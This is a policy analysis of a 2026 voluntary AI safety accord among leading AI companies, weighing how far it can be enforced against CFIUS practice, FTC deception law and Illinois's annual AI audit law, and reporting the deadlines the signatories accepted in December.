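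Several of the dismissals rest on this point. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Kimberlee Weatherall and Luiza Jarovsky made much the same complaint. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gary Marcus was more concerned that the accord might displace regulation.

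The case for the accord is that it commits leading companies to a sensible structure before anyone knows what the detailed rules should be. National Law Review compares this structure to those at banks and public companies, where managers are not the only judges of whether their controls work. AI companies know more about their systems than regulators do, and a law that specified every safeguard could soon be out of date. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", according to Prokerala's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). The accord's text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

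Whether the accord is a first step depends on how it compares with what came before. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that in June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release. Under the accord, auditors chosen by the companies do the examining. That looks like a step away from government oversight, although a company could take part in both.

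### The test for foreign investment

In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless* (Council on Foreign Relations, 1 October 2026), Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), applied the committee's four-part test to the accord. An agreement passes if it is effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. CFIUS itself only has to find that its conditions on a foreign purchase are "reasonably calculated" to meet those standards.

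Martin judged the accord as a whole. Going through it clause by clause gives a more mixed result:

| What companies should do | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control what models do | Depends on the limits each company sets | Only with access to internal systems | Only if that access continues | No |
| Empower an internal team | Yes, if it can stop a launch | Its existence is, but its power is hard to see from outside | Only from inside | No |
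| Use an outside auditor | Yes, if the auditor has access and can report bad news | Yes, if the company names the auditor | Only if audits are repeated | No |
| Create a board committee | Depends on what its members are told | Yes, if the company announces it | Partly, through company reports | No |
| Meet to set standards | Depends on the standards | Yes, if the companies publish them | Yes, if they publish each revision | No |

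One added sentence in the accord could remove most of the "ifs" by requiring each company to name its auditor and publish the findings once a year. Outsiders could then check compliance with the audit clause without a new law. Enforcement is harder. According to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*, a legal guide, a company that breaks an important term of an agreement with CFIUS can be fined $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The committee can also reopen its review and recommend that the president force a sale.

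CFIUS can obtain such terms because the companies need its approval. The White House was not offering AI companies anything comparable, with one possible exception. Amodei had asked the government to relax antitrust law so that competitors could cooperate on safety, and Martin thinks the president's signature could be read as a signal that federal enforcers would tolerate the meetings. If the government granted a formal exemption only to companies that maintain all four layers of control, it could withdraw the exemption from any that stopped doing so.

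The Department of Justice, which helps to apply the test, also considers whether it can trust the company. If it has reason to expect a violation, it refuses the agreement rather than rely on monitors to catch the breach. A company's motives matter even when an agreement can be enforced, because inspectors can't see everything. Binding agreements also have weaknesses. In 2024 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that CFIUS had no documented committee-wide process for deciding when to take enforcement action, and officials said this had made it harder to respond to some violations.

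Martin doubts that the accord will be effective mainly because of money. He argues that companies will move staff and computing power from capability to safety only if extra spending on safety is at least as profitable as spending on capability. He cites a report that Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, and the accord does nothing to ease that pressure. This is a good reason to doubt that the accord will slow anyone down, but a weaker reason to doubt the audits, since an auditor who finds an unlocked system may get it fixed simply because the fix is cheap. The record of Responsible Care also suggests that companies will probably appoint the teams and auditors, but that the accord will be least reliable when an auditor's findings would delay an important launch.

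### Broken promises as deception

An accord without penalties may still have legal consequences. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has pointed out that a company that breaks a public promise may be guilty of deception. The FTC can act against businesses that mislead consumers, even if they made the promise voluntarily. It has used this power in dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary code for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States.

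To win, the FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. The companies have made it easier to show that their statements mattered. Zuckerberg said the purpose of the accord was to give the public and "our customers confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", as Prokerala reports. Meta would find it awkward to argue later that no customer cared. Showing that a statement was misleading is harder, because a company that only says what it believes it and others should do has said little that can turn out to be false. The case would be much stronger if a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had.

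Deception law gives companies an unfortunate incentive to make vague promises, because the more precise a promise is, the easier it is to prove that they broke it. A cautious company lawyer will therefore prefer "believe" and "should", words that Martin says a government lawyer would immediately strike from an agreement with CFIUS.

The penalty for a first offence is also small. The FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop and to accept supervision, and it can seek large fines only if the company breaks that order. For example, Facebook, now Meta, settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but agreed to outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the settlement.

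Some invented figures show the difference this makes. Suppose a company can save $20 million by skipping an audit, and there is a 10% chance that the FTC will prove it broke its word. If a first order would cost the company $30 million in legal fees and extra reporting, the expected cost of skipping the audit is

0.10 × $30 million = $3 million,

and the company saves money by breaking the promise. If it is already under an order that covers the promise, and a breach would bring a fine of $1 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, and the audit is the cheaper choice. Deception law is therefore a weak deterrent to a company with a clean record and a strong one to a company that the FTC has already caught.

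Enforcement has other limits. The law forbids a company to mislead people but lets it change its mind and say so, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The president who sponsored the accord also appoints the FTC's commissioners, although state attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. The remedy also comes late. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports a related exchange about the accord, in which David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, said that existing law already punishes neglect, and safety advocates replied that it does so only after the damage.

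### Annual audits in Illinois

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large AI developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. A developer cannot skip a difficult year or end the duty by revising its own policy. The accord also calls for outside audits, but it originally set no date for the first one and still sets no interval between them, so a signatory could hire an auditor once, announce a good result and stop.

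The accord's one advantage is speed. If the signatories hire auditors by the end of 2026, they will have them at least a year before the Illinois requirement begins. They could use that time to work out what an audit of an AI company should contain, which would improve the Illinois audits.

A legal duty or an early start does not make an auditor independent. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares AI audits with those of UL, an organisation that tests consumer products. Manufacturers pay UL for rigorous tests because their customers want safe products. AI developers' customers have less reason to demand a strict auditor, because much of the danger falls on third parties, such as a business whose computers a model attacks. The article recommends something closer to car insurance, where insurers pay for accidents and so lose money if they underestimate the risk.

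Facebook's experience supports the worry. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired to carry out assessments under its settlement with the FTC, found that the company's privacy controls were working effectively between 2015 and 2017. During that period Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained the data of a large number of its users. The assessments were compulsory, regular and external, but they still missed a major privacy failure.

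### What had happened by December

On 3 December 2026 officials met representatives of all six signatories and announced dates for parts of the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would put the controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

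The dates are an improvement, because anyone can now tell when a company is late, if it discloses whom it has hired. But the auditors are, oddly, due a month before the standards, so at first they may have nothing definite to audit against. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones. The announcement set no penalty for missing any of the dates.

Appointing an auditor will be better evidence of the accord's influence at some companies than at others. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit outside evaluators before they signed, so they would probably have done so anyway. If Meta, Nvidia or xAI appoints an auditor with similar access, that will be stronger evidence that the accord had an effect. The meetings on standards might also have happened without the accord, since Martin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reportedly begun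 talks on safety before it.

Republic World's *NVIDIA Sets Up New Board Committee to Oversee National Security, Export Controls* reports that Nvidia's new board committee will oversee national security policy, compliance with export controls and the risks of global trade. These duties do not include the oversight of model safety that the accord describes. Anyone who counts committees to measure compliance with the accord will therefore have to check what each one does.

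The accord's supporters also expect it to lead to law. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. All the deadlines the companies accepted in December will have passed by then, so the force could say which companies had met them and recommend making the four layers compulsory.

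Congress could also stop states from requiring independent evaluations, as Wiblin says the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would do. That would put the Illinois audits at risk before the first one takes place. If Congress passed such a bill without replacing the state requirements with a national one, Marcus would have a specific example of a stronger measure that was lost. He would still need evidence that the accord helped the bill pass, such as sponsors citing the companies' voluntary audits as a reason the state rules were unnecessary.
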